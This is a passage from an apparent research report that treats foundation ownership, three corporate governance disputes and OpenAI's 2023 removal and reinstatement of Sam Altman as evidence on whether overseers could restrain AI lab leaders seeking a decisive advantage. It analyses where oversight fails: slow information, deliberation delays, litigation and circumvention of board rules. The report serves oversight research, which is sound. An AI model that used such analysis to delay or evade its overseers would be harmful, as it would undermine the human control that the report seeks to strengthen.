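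The effect also disappeared among the 67 companies that a foundation owned outright, where the estimate of *b* was 0.09. The effect of distance may therefore depend partly on outside shareholders, who complain when results are poor. OpenAI and Anthropic both have outside investors, but they would probably complain sooner about lost profits than about a dangerous concentration of power.

A stock-market listing, such as the one Anthropic plans, also seems unlikely to improve oversight. Listed companies in the Danish sample earned far more than unlisted ones, but the difference disappeared once Hansmann and Thomsen took the other features into account. Schröder and Thomsen found that, internationally, listed foundation-owned companies earned about 3.4 percentage points less on their assets than similar private ones. They suspect that outside shareholders' demand for quick earnings weakens the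 foundation's commitment.

Hansmann and Thomsen explain their main result by saying that distance turns overseers into "virtual owners". They receive information and face decisions in roughly the form a real owner would, which should limit lobbying and groupthink. Distance may also change the overseers' loyalties. Someone who sits only on the foundation's board may come to see themselves as standing in for the dead founder, and the company as a means to the founder's ends. In their 2018 revision, Hansmann and Thomsen argued that only this change of loyalty could explain why people with no financial reward for success work so hard for it, but they conceded that their data could not separate it from the other explanations.

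If these studies are right about loyalty, overseers who see themselves as guardians of a lab's charter might hold to it even while the company prospers. But the Danish overseers could judge their success from audited accounts and often a share price. No comparable figure exists for how close a lab's leaders are to escaping control.

### Independence against information

Distance between a foundation's board and its company presumably helps only up to a point. Hansmann and Thomsen remark that a board whose members lived and met in Tahiti would be unlikely to govern a Danish company well. They therefore broke down returns by the share of foundation board members who also sat on the company board.

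| Share of the foundation's board also on the company board | Share of observations | Average return on assets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3.5% |
| Up to 25% | 16% | 9.4% |
| 25% to 50% | 17% | 4.5% |
| 50% to 75% | 18% | 4.0% |
| 75% to just under 100% | 3% | 4.5% |
| All | 39% | 4.0% |

The best results came where one or two members of a typical six-person foundation board also sat on the company board. This fits the idea that overseers know too little when the boards share no members, and judge their own decisions when the same people fill both. These results call for caution because the first row covers only about eight companies and the averages do not adjust for size or industry. The distance score also assigns the maximum value for board separation whether the boards share two members or none, so the main regression cannot detect any harm from complete separation.

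Studies of American companies point to the same dilemma. They have generally found that adding independent directors makes no significant difference to performance, and the usual explanation is that outsiders are more objective but know less about the company. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that a foundation's overseers differ because they serve a separate organisation, and Danish prosecutors have brought cases against overseers for favouring the company at the foundation's expense. Their argument is reasonable, but the American samples are much larger than the Danish one and give little reason to think that independence helps poorly informed people.

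Denmark's foundation-owned banks, of which there were about ten, show the danger of too much overlap between a foundation's board and its company's board. Until 2011, the law required more than half of the foundation's board members to sit on the bank's board as well. Some of these banks failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed a lack of active ownership. The Danish parliament then dropped the requirement after seeing Hansmann and Thomsen's early results. A few failures in a worldwide crisis prove little about board structure, but they do show that overseers can sit on a company's board and still not stop it from taking excessive risks.

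Overlap between the foundation and company boards should bring problems to the foundation's attention sooner. It may also lengthen deliberation, because the shared members may first have to admit that they approved the policy that caused the problem. OpenAI, where nearly the same people sit on both boards, has chosen information over independence. One or two shared members would be a sensible compromise if they passed on warnings early to colleagues with no past decision to defend, although the shared members would still know only what management told the company board.

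### Turnover among managers: patience or weak discipline

Chief executives of foundation-owned companies keep their jobs for a long time. In Hansmann and Thomsen's sample, 6.5% of them left each year, which implies an average tenure of about 15 years. *The Governance of Industrial Foundations* (Børsting, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014) cites an average of about six years for the United States.

Børsting and colleagues distinguish two mistakes, dismissing a good manager too early and dismissing a bad one too late. Low turnover could mean that foundations avoid the first or commit the second. One way to tell is to compare turnover after losses with that at other companies. Patient foundations would keep managers through ordinary years but dismiss them after a loss about as readily as other owners do. If oversight were weak, managers at foundation-owned companies would be less likely to lose their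 jobs than managers elsewhere, even after losses.

Børsting and colleagues studied Danish companies with at least 20 employees between 2003 and 2011 and found evidence that foundation-owned companies are more patient with their executives. In the raw figures, executives left foundation-owned companies slightly more often, because these companies are larger and have more executives. After adjusting for this and other differences, the odds of an executive leaving were about 20% lower at foundation-owned companies with at least 100 employees. A loss more than doubled the odds of a departure in the same year, and this effect was no weaker at foundation-owned companies.

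The study of long-term ownership reached a similar result with a different method. Thomsen and colleagues estimated that foundation-owned companies lost 0.07 fewer managers a year than comparable companies. After a loss-making year, departures rose by 0.086 more at foundation-owned companies than at the others, which cancels the difference. This larger rise was clearest in comparison with family firms, where dismissing a poor manager may mean dismissing a relative. Among companies with at least 100 employees, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

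Børsting and colleagues found weak evidence that losses forced out fewer directors of operating companies under foundation ownership, but the result disappeared when they used the previous year's losses. The paper's abstract reverses the findings for executives and directors, but its tables and conclusion agree with each other. The researchers also counted a company as foundation-owned if a foundation had any stake in it, so some of these foundations had no power to dismiss anyone.

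These averages combine close and distant foundations, which behaved differently. When distance was zero, Hansmann and Thomsen found no significant link between a company's returns and the replacement of its chief executive, which looks like weak discipline. At a company just breaking even, each extra point of distance nearly doubled the odds of a change. The more distant the foundation, the more poor returns increased the chief executive's risk of being replaced. So foundations in general seem patient rather than weak at discipline, but those that are hard to tell apart from their companies do seem to discipline weakly.

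The finding about distance rests on only about 39 changes of chief executive, or 6.5% a year across the sample. None of the three studies could separate dismissals from retirements and voluntary moves. A planned succession at age 65 counts the same as a dismissal, and distant foundations may simply be better at planning successions.

A more serious difficulty in applying these results to an AI lab is that overseers in the Danish studies were reacting to poor financial results, which auditors confirm and executives find hard to explain away. Leaders approaching a decisive advantage would probably have excellent results. Hansmann and Thomsen's estimates imply that one more point of distance raises the odds of replacing a chief executive by about two-thirds at a company earning 5% on its assets, but by only about a fifth at one earning 20%. Distant overseers are good at noticing commercial failure,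 but to act against a successful executive they would need a different kind of evidence and the confidence to give it more weight than the profits.

### Reaction time and resistance

All of these studies use annual data. Børsting and colleagues treat a departure in the same calendar year as the loss as a fairly quick reaction, while Thomsen and colleagues look for departures in the year after it. An executive dismissed by the board two days after bad news and one dismissed eight months later could look identical in either dataset. The figures therefore cannot establish whether foundation boards need days or months in an emergency. They do show the pace of ordinary business, in which even company directors usually change only at the annual general meeting. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a lab's models would make two years of ordinary progress between annual meetings.

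The studies are even less informative about executives resisting removal. Their turnover figures come from official registers and company reports, which record who holds an office. If an executive lost the title but kept access to the company's systems, the data would show a normal departure.

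## Case histories: foundations and mission boards in conflict with companies

Company announcements and court filings give exact dates, which annual statistics lack, and in three disputes those dates are enough to measure parts of the response time. In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of Novo Nordisk's board. In 2016 the holding company of India's Tata group, which charitable trusts control, removed its chairman, Cyrus Mistry. The independent directors of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's have been fighting its owners, on and off, since 2021. The overseers had voting control in the first two disputes, but the Ben & Jerry's directors had only a contract.

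### Novo Nordisk in 2025

Novo Nordisk pioneered the new class of weight-loss drugs and was briefly the most valuable company in Europe. It then lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly and to cheap copies of its own drug. By October 2025 its shares had fallen 56% in twelve months, according to Hipwell and Parker's *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change* (2025). The main events of that year were:

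- May: The company board announced the removal of the chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen. The company board and the foundation had at first disagreed about replacing him, according to BioSpace.
- August: Mike Doustdar took over as chief executive.
- 10 September: The company announced Doustdar's restructuring plans.
- 21 October: Talks between the foundation and the company board over new directors had failed. The company board called a shareholder meeting, and seven of its twelve members said they would not stand for election.
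- 14 November: The seven left, and shareholders elected four new directors, including the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, as chair of the company.

The formal procedure took 24 days from the announcement to the vote, three more than the legal minimum. The Danish Companies Act, in the English text from the Danish Business Authority (2023), requires listed companies to give three to five weeks' notice of a general meeting. Shareholders of most unlisted companies can waive the notice if they all agree, but those of a listed company cannot. The meeting opened online at 2 p.m., and Novo Nordisk (2025) had published the results by 3:21.

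A resisting company board could have delayed the vote. Shareholders with 5% of the capital may demand an extraordinary meeting, and the company board then has two weeks to send out the notice. If it took the full two weeks, the vote would come five to seven weeks after the demand. If it never sent the notice, the Danish Business Authority would have to call the meeting at a shareholder's request, and the Act's section on this sets no deadline for the Authority.

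Even 24 days could be too long at a fast-moving AI lab. In the earlier worked example, a tenfold speed-up let leaders do without their staff after 18 days, so the notice period alone would have made the overseers too late. The OpenAI Foundation avoids this particular delay because it needs no shareholder vote.

At Novo Nordisk, the notice period was short compared with the months that preceded it. About five months passed between the chief executive's removal in May and the October announcement, and the shares had slumped before the removal. When the company published its second-quarter results, both boards said they were aligned. Sørensen later told investors that they had agreed only on "the candidates", as BioSpace reported. The company board wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep some existing members for continuity, while the foundation wanted a faster and broader change.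 Novo Nordisk (2025) announced on 21 October that the two had been unable to reach "a common understanding". Waiting for the annual meeting on 26 March 2026 would have added 132 days. In its own statement on 21 October, the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said it was acting sooner because the environment was moving fast.

A lack of information is unlikely to explain these months, since the share price and Eli Lilly's gains were public. Sørensen had also run Novo Nordisk for sixteen years and had joined the company board as an observer as part of the change of chief executive. He called the board's slow response to the American market "a huge failure". Some of that criticism also applies to the foundation, because Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of its investment company, had sat on the same board since 2017. Most of the delay was spent in deliberation, as two groups of experienced people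 looked at much the same facts and disagreed about how much to change.

Enforcement was easy because nobody resisted. The election needed only a simple majority, which the foundation had by itself. The company board cited this control as one of its reasons for calling the meeting, and the seven directors left without forcing a vote on their removal. The foundation also fully supported the chief executive, Doustdar, in his appointment and plans, so employees did not have to choose between two sets of instructions. A lab's overseers would more likely be acting against the chief executive, and in that respect the removal of Jørgensen is a closer comparison. About three months passed between the announcement of his removal and his successor's first day. A drug company can manage with a handover that long, but it would be too slow for a lab whose board feared its chief executive.

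Acting quickly also had drawbacks. Novo Nordisk's *Candidate for the Board of Directors will not seek election* (2025) reports that one of the foundation's candidates, a former head of research at Pfizer, withdrew for personal reasons the day before the vote. The foundation had no replacement ready, which left five directors elected by shareholders, three of whom held posts at the foundation or its investment company. Novo Nordisk's *Notice convening Extraordinary General Meeting* (2025) had stated the aim that at least half would be independent. Sørensen admitted that the foundation would have liked longer to prepare. Keeping a list of willing replacements could help a foundation avoid some of these problems, and an AI lab's overseers would need such a list even more, since they might have only days to fill the seats.

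### Tata and Cyrus Mistry, 2016 to 2021

Mistry's family owned a minority stake in Tata Sons, the group's holding company, partly through a company called Cyrus Investments, and took the dispute over his removal to court. The litigation outlasted the removal by years:

- October 2016: The board of Tata Sons removed Mistry.
- 18 December 2019: India's company law appeal tribunal ruled in Mistry's favour and ordered his reinstatement.
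- 26 March 2021: The Supreme Court set that order aside, in a judgment covering fifteen separate appeals, according to Gaur's *Chronicles of Tata-Mistry* (2021).

The Supreme Court gave its judgment about four years and five months after the removal, and the case continued after that. Cyrus Investments asked for a review, and one judge dissented from the resulting order in *Cyrus Investments Pvt. Ltd. & Anr. v. Tata Consultancy Services Limited* because they saw no valid ground for a review. On 19 May 2022 the court was still ruling on an application from Mistry, in *Tata Consultancy Services Ltd. v. Cyrus Investments Pvt. Ltd. and Others* (2022).

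The family could bring a legal challenge because they were shareholders. Uppala's *Case Summary* (2026) lists the provisions in dispute, including the sections of India's Companies Act on "oppression and mismanagement" and on removing directors. The first lets shareholders ask a tribunal for relief from the way the majority runs a company. A dismissed executive who has a large shareholding, or allies with one, can therefore broaden a dispute over the dismissal to include how the controlling owner treats the other shareholders. Founders and early investors at AI labs often have such holdings.

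However, Tata Sons did not need a court's permission to remove Mistry, so he lost the chair at once and had to fight the case from outside. The appeal tribunal's order could have brought him back, but Tata Consultancy Services, a group company, applied for a stay (*Tata Consultancy Services Limited versus Cyrus Investments Pvt Ltd*, 2021), and the Supreme Court suspended the order while it considered the appeals. The slowness of the courts therefore helped the trusts, because the people they had chosen ran the group in the meantime.

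At an AI lab, the overseers could be the ones who had to sue and wait, if a dismissed chief executive kept practical command of the systems. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the top score on Epoch's index would rise by about 60 points during a case as long as Mistry's. Few cases would last that long, and courts can issue temporary orders much sooner, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how far AI could advance before a final ruling.

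The 2019 ruling also shows a risk for overseers who do win control, because the tribunal declared Tata Sons wrong more than three years after the removal. Davidson's point that people in a coup tend to follow whoever they expect to win applies here too. If engineers at a lab thought a court might reinstate the old chief executive, some would hesitate to lock that person out of the systems.

The Mistry case shows that a holding company with firm control can replace its chairman before a court has considered the question. It is not evidence that foundations learn or decide quickly, because the litigation dates show only how long it took to settle who was in charge, not when the trustees first doubted Mistry or how long they discussed the matter before October 2016.

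### Ben & Jerry's, 2000 to 2026

At Ben & Jerry's, the board responsible for the social mission sits below the owner instead of above it. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to leave an independent board in charge of that mission. According to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which presents the directors' side, the merger agreement gave the board "primary responsibility" for the mission and the integrity of the brand, and let it block the chief executive's decisions on new products, product standards, marketing and the use of the trademark. The board's independent members chose their own successors, and Unilever could remove one only if a majority of the others asked it to in writing.

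*Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (ConfectioneryNews, 2026) explains that Ben & Jerry’s owner kept control of financial and operational decisions. Because the owner held the company's shares, the independent directors had no shareholder votes and relied on a contract that was supposed to last for ever. According to the brief, Unilever's chief counsel at the time said, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

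For about two decades the arrangement seems to have worked tolerably well. The brief credits the independent board with preventing the closure of a plant in Vermont, resisting cheaper ingredients and adopting standards that excluded genetically modified ones. It is an interested party's account, but it suggests that mission rights can influence a company while the owner is willing to respect them. The arrangement broke down over politics:

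- July 2020: The independent board decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The company announced the decision a year later, in 2021.
- June 2022: Unilever announced a deal to sell the Israeli business to Avi Zinger, whose company held the local licence.
- 5 July 2022: Ben & Jerry's sued to block the deal, as Fortune (2022) reported.
- 22 August 2022: A federal judge refused to halt it, because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to Just Food.
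- December 2022: The two sides settled, and Unilever promised to respect the independent board's authority.
- November 2024: The independent board sued again. It accused Unilever of silencing its support for Palestinians and, in a version of the complaint covered by Fortune (2025) in January 2025, broadened the case.
- December 2025: Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became the new owner.
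- 1 January 2026: No independent directors remained on the board.
- 21 August 2026: A judge dismissed most of the second lawsuit.
- 26 August 2026: Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors.

The West Bank decision shows how little a board can do without operational control. Unilever shareholders who had lost money sued because the company had not told them about the board's July 2020 decision, but their suit failed. The judge reasoned that Unilever had kept operational control over whether to carry the decision out, according to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott*. The independent directors had made a valid decision within their remit, but they depended on Unilever to act on it. Two years later Unilever undid the decision by selling the business.

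Unilever maintained that the sale had already closed by the time the independent directors went to court. The court took 48 days to reject their emergency request. In the settlement, the directors received a renewed promise and money for causes they supported, including $5 million for organisations their chair would choose. But the licensee kept the permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel, which the directors had been trying to prevent.

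Ben & Jerry's independent directors also lost influence over management. Chief executive David Stever left in March 2025. The board alleged that Unilever had forced him out for supporting it, while Unilever said he had resigned voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). In September 2025 co-founder Jerry Greenfield quit after 47 years, complaining that the brand had lost its independence, as Chapman (2025) reported in *Jerry of Ben & Jerry’s quits, claiming Unilever has destroyed ‘independence’*. His departure attracted attention but gave the directors no new power.

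The new owner then avoided the ban on removing directors by changing who was eligible to serve. It retroactively applied a nine-year limit, which ended the terms of three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). In all, six of the eight board members left, and only the new chief executive, Jochanan Senf, and a director appointed by Unilever remained. Magnum argued that it had not removed anyone, because the directors had become ineligible, some through long service and others through misconduct or breaches of policy. The directors called this a breach of the merger agreement and asked for an injunction. *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum* (McQuiston, 2026) describes how the brand's charitable foundation joined the case after the owner stopped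 funding it.

In his ruling of 21 August, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, largely on the question of who was allowed to sue. He acknowledged a tension in the merger agreement, which gave the board authority over parts of the business but restricted its directors' power to go to court. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes a passage describing the directors' powers as "limited and outlined exhaustively". Those powers did not include suing on the company's behalf, which Magnum had argued only the chief executive could do. Senf, the chief executive, had spent much of his career at Unilever, so the directors had little reason to expect him to sue its successor.

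The directors can still pursue part of the case, challenging the new eligibility rules and suing over payments that they say Unilever owed under the 2022 settlement. A win on eligibility might establish that Magnum was wrong to exclude them. But by the time of the ruling the board had been without independent directors for nearly eight months, and the company announced three new ones five days later. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that Ben Cohen, the other founder, argued that the company had added them improperly. A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement.

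The lawsuit was still going on in December, and the charitable foundation expected to close by the end of the year for lack of funds, although Magnum disputed its account. Senf told Brady (2026), in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry’s while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*, that "the management team is running the business." Sales had grown by more than 9% in the third quarter. Too few customers or employees had left to hurt the company, so the owner was under little commercial pressure to give way.

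*AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk*, a legal study of the same history, draws nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that guardians whom investors cannot remove are dangerous to both investors and the mission. Its main evidence is the backlash of 2021, when Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value and several American states sold their holdings. It describes a similar danger at OpenAI, whose board tried to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, and argues that Anthropic's trust is preferable because a large enough majority of investors can end the arrangement.

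The study is right that a board can damage its own cause by picking a fight it cannot win. But the idea that the Ben & Jerry's directors were too secure is weaker after 2026, when the owner removed them within weeks without their consent. If investors can also end a lab's trust, its trustees face a similar weakness when they need to stop something profitable. The power to end the trust reassures investors, but it would also give management an incentive to delay and seek investors' help.

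### What made the difference

The three disputes differed in what the overseers held and in who ran the company while people argued.

| | Novo Nordisk | Tata | Ben & Jerry's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers' power | Most shareholder votes | Control of the holding company | Contract rights without shareholder votes |
| Formal change | 24 days from announcement to vote | Immediate loss of the chair | None that the overseers could impose |
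| Litigation | None | About 4 years 5 months to the main judgment | More than 4 years after the first lawsuit, with a gap of nearly 2 years, and unfinished |
| In charge during the dispute | A chief executive the foundation supported | People chosen by Tata Sons | The owner's management |

Removal can be quick when the overseers hold the votes and the people below them comply. Both conditions held at Novo Nordisk. At Tata, the overseers had enough votes to remove Mistry, but he refused to accept the decision, and for years it was uncertain whether it would stand. The Ben & Jerry's directors had detailed rights but could not carry out even a decision that those rights covered.

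In both of the disputes that went to court, delay helped whoever was running the company. Even if a lab's overseers had as much legal power as the Novo Nordisk Foundation, they might still face the same wait for a ruling as the Ben & Jerry's directors, despite having a much stronger case.

The rules on who may serve as an overseer can matter as much as the power to remove a chief executive. Magnum changed the conditions of membership, which removed the people who would have argued with it about the social mission. Overseers who learned of such a change only when it took effect would have to defend their own seats before they could deal with anything else, so they would take longer to decide.

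### Why the cases give no average

These three disputes are known because they became public, so averaging their timelines would not show how quickly foundation boards normally respond. When a foundation's chair persuades a chief executive by telephone to drop a plan, no company announcement records how long it took, and leaving out such cases makes foundations look slower than they are. Cases where overseers never notice a problem, or notice it and do nothing, are also missing. Their absence makes foundations look faster, and nobody knows which group is larger.

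The measured response times also depend on which event counts as the start. Novo Nordisk's response took 24 days counted from the October announcement, about six months from the chief executive's removal, and longer from the fall in the shares. For Tata, the dates before the removal are missing. The Ben & Jerry's case has no end date, so it gives only a minimum response time. To estimate an average, researchers would need to list all foundation-owned companies and record every serious warning that reached the overseers, including those that led to no action.

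## The removal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's board had more direct control over the company than the Novo Nordisk Foundation has over Novo Nordisk. It was the board of a non-profit that governed everything OpenAI did, including the commercial subsidiary behind ChatGPT, and it could dismiss the chief executive without a shareholder vote or a second board's approval. On Friday 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were losing their seats.

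Altman's removal and return is the closest there has been to a real test of whether a non-profit board can restrain the head of a leading AI lab. It is an imperfect test for this report's question, because the directors did not accuse Altman of trying to seize power and no lab then had anything like a decisive advantage. Much of the evidence came out only in the spring of 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), the jury took less than two hours to side with the defence, which had argued that Musk knew of the commercial plans and sued too late. The verdict did not settle whether the directors had been right about Altman.

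### What the directors knew

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, its chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. OpenAI (2023) noted in announcing the dismissal that the independent directors held no equity in the company. These directors relied on the company's leaders for information, and McCauley testified that they came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

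Toner learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. She testified at trial that this did not surprise her because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said the entire board had objected.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes other surprises. That winter Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, but Toner later found that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Directors also discovered that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it. In a 2024 podcast quoted by Fortune (2024), Toner said that Altman had withheld information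 for years and sometimes lied outright. She said he always had an excuse that made the board's concerns seem minor, so for a long time nothing happened.

The directors were already uneasy, and they acted after two executives confided in them. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, testified that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever had similar worries, and Toner said the dismissal began with his approach to her. She described a pattern of behaviour, rather than a single cause, that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

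The three outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to them, as a disappearing email. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever explained that he had expected Altman to find a way to shut the discussions down if Altman heard about them.

The memo drew on fewer sources than its length suggests. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He named colleagues who could confirm particular episodes but did not speak to them, and he knew of no director who had. One accusation concerned GPT-4 Turbo and OpenAI's internal safety board, which reviewed new models before release, but Sutskever conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review. Murati did know first-hand what Altman had told her. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports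 her testimony that he had wrongly claimed the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. Altman told the jury that he was honest and disagreed with the testimony against him.

Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, and ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that he spent months gathering evidence. He spent part of that year waiting until the board might have the votes to remove Altman. He said in his deposition that removal was not feasible until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman, which happened only after several directors had left for other reasons.

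### From the vote to the reinstatement

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026).

Altman learned of his removal on Friday, in a video call while he was attending a motor race in Las Vegas. The public announcement gave one reason, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had learned of the plan only moments before the board carried it out. The board removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay at the company. He quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report of three more departures, including that of the senior researcher Jakub Pachocki. McCauley testified that directors heard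 that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

Over the weekend the directors explored opposite courses. Altman texted Murati to complain that the board had been saying all weekend that it wanted him back. Sutskever recalled that the board also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the idea went no further.

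By Sunday the board had lost the support of Murati, its interim chief executive, who would not sign its statement standing by its decision to remove Altman. The directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, which indicate that she had already rehired him. She told him that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" so long as he did not control artificial general intelligence (AGI), the human-level AI that OpenAI was trying to build.

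On Monday Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, as Good Morning America reported. It also offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. Employees sent the board a letter threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft. Field puts the eventual number of signatures at more than 750. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, gives more than 700 out of about 770 employees. By either count, over 90% of the company threatened to leave. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever added his four days after signing the document that dismissed Altman. The board could not rely even on Shear, who threatened to resign unless it showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

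On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner gave up their seats and D'Angelo kept his. The two new directors were Bret Taylor, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, and Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard.

### The outside review and the dispute over motives

The departing directors made an outside investigation a condition of their leaving, according to *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December, which finished on 8 March 2024 after conducting dozens of interviews and reviewing more than 30,000 documents.

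According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and had described its reasons accurately, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company. It attributed the decision to what Taylor called "simply a breakdown in trust" (OODA Loop, 2024), and ruled out as causes any concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers.

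Some of the later testimony is hard to separate from concerns about safety. Murati's story about the safety board is one example, although she said her own concerns were entirely about management. McCauley testified to growing doubts about the board's oversight just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Some directors took the memos as proof that Altman could not be trusted with such a technology, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). David Schizer, an expert on non-profits whom Musk's side paid to testify, said a board could not accept a chief executive who skipped a safety review and misled others about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove those facts.

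These accounts conflict less than they seem to. WilmerHale's finding means that no particular dangerous product led to the vote. The directors complained that they could not rely on the person who told them whether products were safe. A board that loses that trust has a safety problem even if every model so far has been harmless, because it might not be told about the first dangerous one.

Outsiders cannot check the review, because OpenAI published only the summary. Zilis testified that she was troubled by how little the public learned from it. The committee also may not have been independent, because Altman had suggested to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo form the board and that Taylor run the investigation. Still, the summary is more believable because it includes findings that were awkward for Altman, notably that the old board's public statement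 was accurate.

### Information, decision and effect

The board performed worst at gathering information. Nearly a year passed between ChatGPT's launch and the dismissal, and for most of that time the outside directors had only scattered discoveries, each of which Altman could explain. They learned more when two senior executives took a personal risk to inform them. Even then, the evidence was largely second-hand, and much of it came from one person. OpenAI later set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. If it had existed earlier, other witnesses might have come forward sooner.

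The directors announced Altman's removal one day after signing the formal decision, whereas Novo Nordisk's shareholders had to wait 24 days for a vote. The board could move this quickly because four directors could act alone. Since October 2025, a company board has stood between the foundation and the chief executive. But the decision followed weeks of private discussion, and Sutskever had waited much longer for a majority. A quick voting procedure saves little time if a board's membership has to change before it can act.

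WilmerHale's criticism that the directors made no full inquiry is fair, but the firm's own inquiry took 91 days. If a lab's progress sped up tenfold, it would make about two and a half years of ordinary progress in that time. A full inquiry would also have required the directors to question many people without Altman finding out. They could instead have made a shorter inquiry by interviewing the witnesses Sutskever named, which might have taken a week or two and would have left them better able to defend their decision.

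The dismissal took legal effect at once but never gave the board practical control. Murati was supposed to carry out the decision but worked to reverse it. The company's lawyers also seem to have been unreliable allies. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner later said one of them had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic. Because the last step failed, the directors never completed their response, so their response time under the timing condition was unlimited.

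### Why the decision did not hold

Poor preparation clearly contributed to Altman's return. The directors appointed Murati without securing her support. Toner said that Murati did not want the job unless they could "legitimize" the decision, which Toner thought only Murati's own backing could do. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati and hundreds of employees were watching each other for a sign, which is the guessing game that Davidson described in coups.

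The board's short public explanation made matters worse, and employees attacked the process in their letter. Sutskever also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, which was a serious misjudgment for someone who worked among them.

But a fuller explanation might not have saved the decision, because the two people best placed to judge the accusations gave way over what they expected other people to do. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, and she told Altman on Sunday night that the directors had walked her through all their reasons, but she still wanted him back. She testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board's process could not be trusted. In June 2026 she still maintained that the company would have "imploded" without her involvement, according to The Next Web's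 *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*. Sutskever likewise said he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell shares, some for millions of dollars. Within hours of the dismissal, Thrive paused the deal and suggested it would go ahead only if Altman returned. Signing the letter therefore helped employees protect their own payouts. Nobody knows how many signed for that reason. Others may have admired Altman or distrusted the board, and some signed after pleas from colleagues. Sutskever, whose stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, according to ABC7 News, denied that he had worried about losing his equity.

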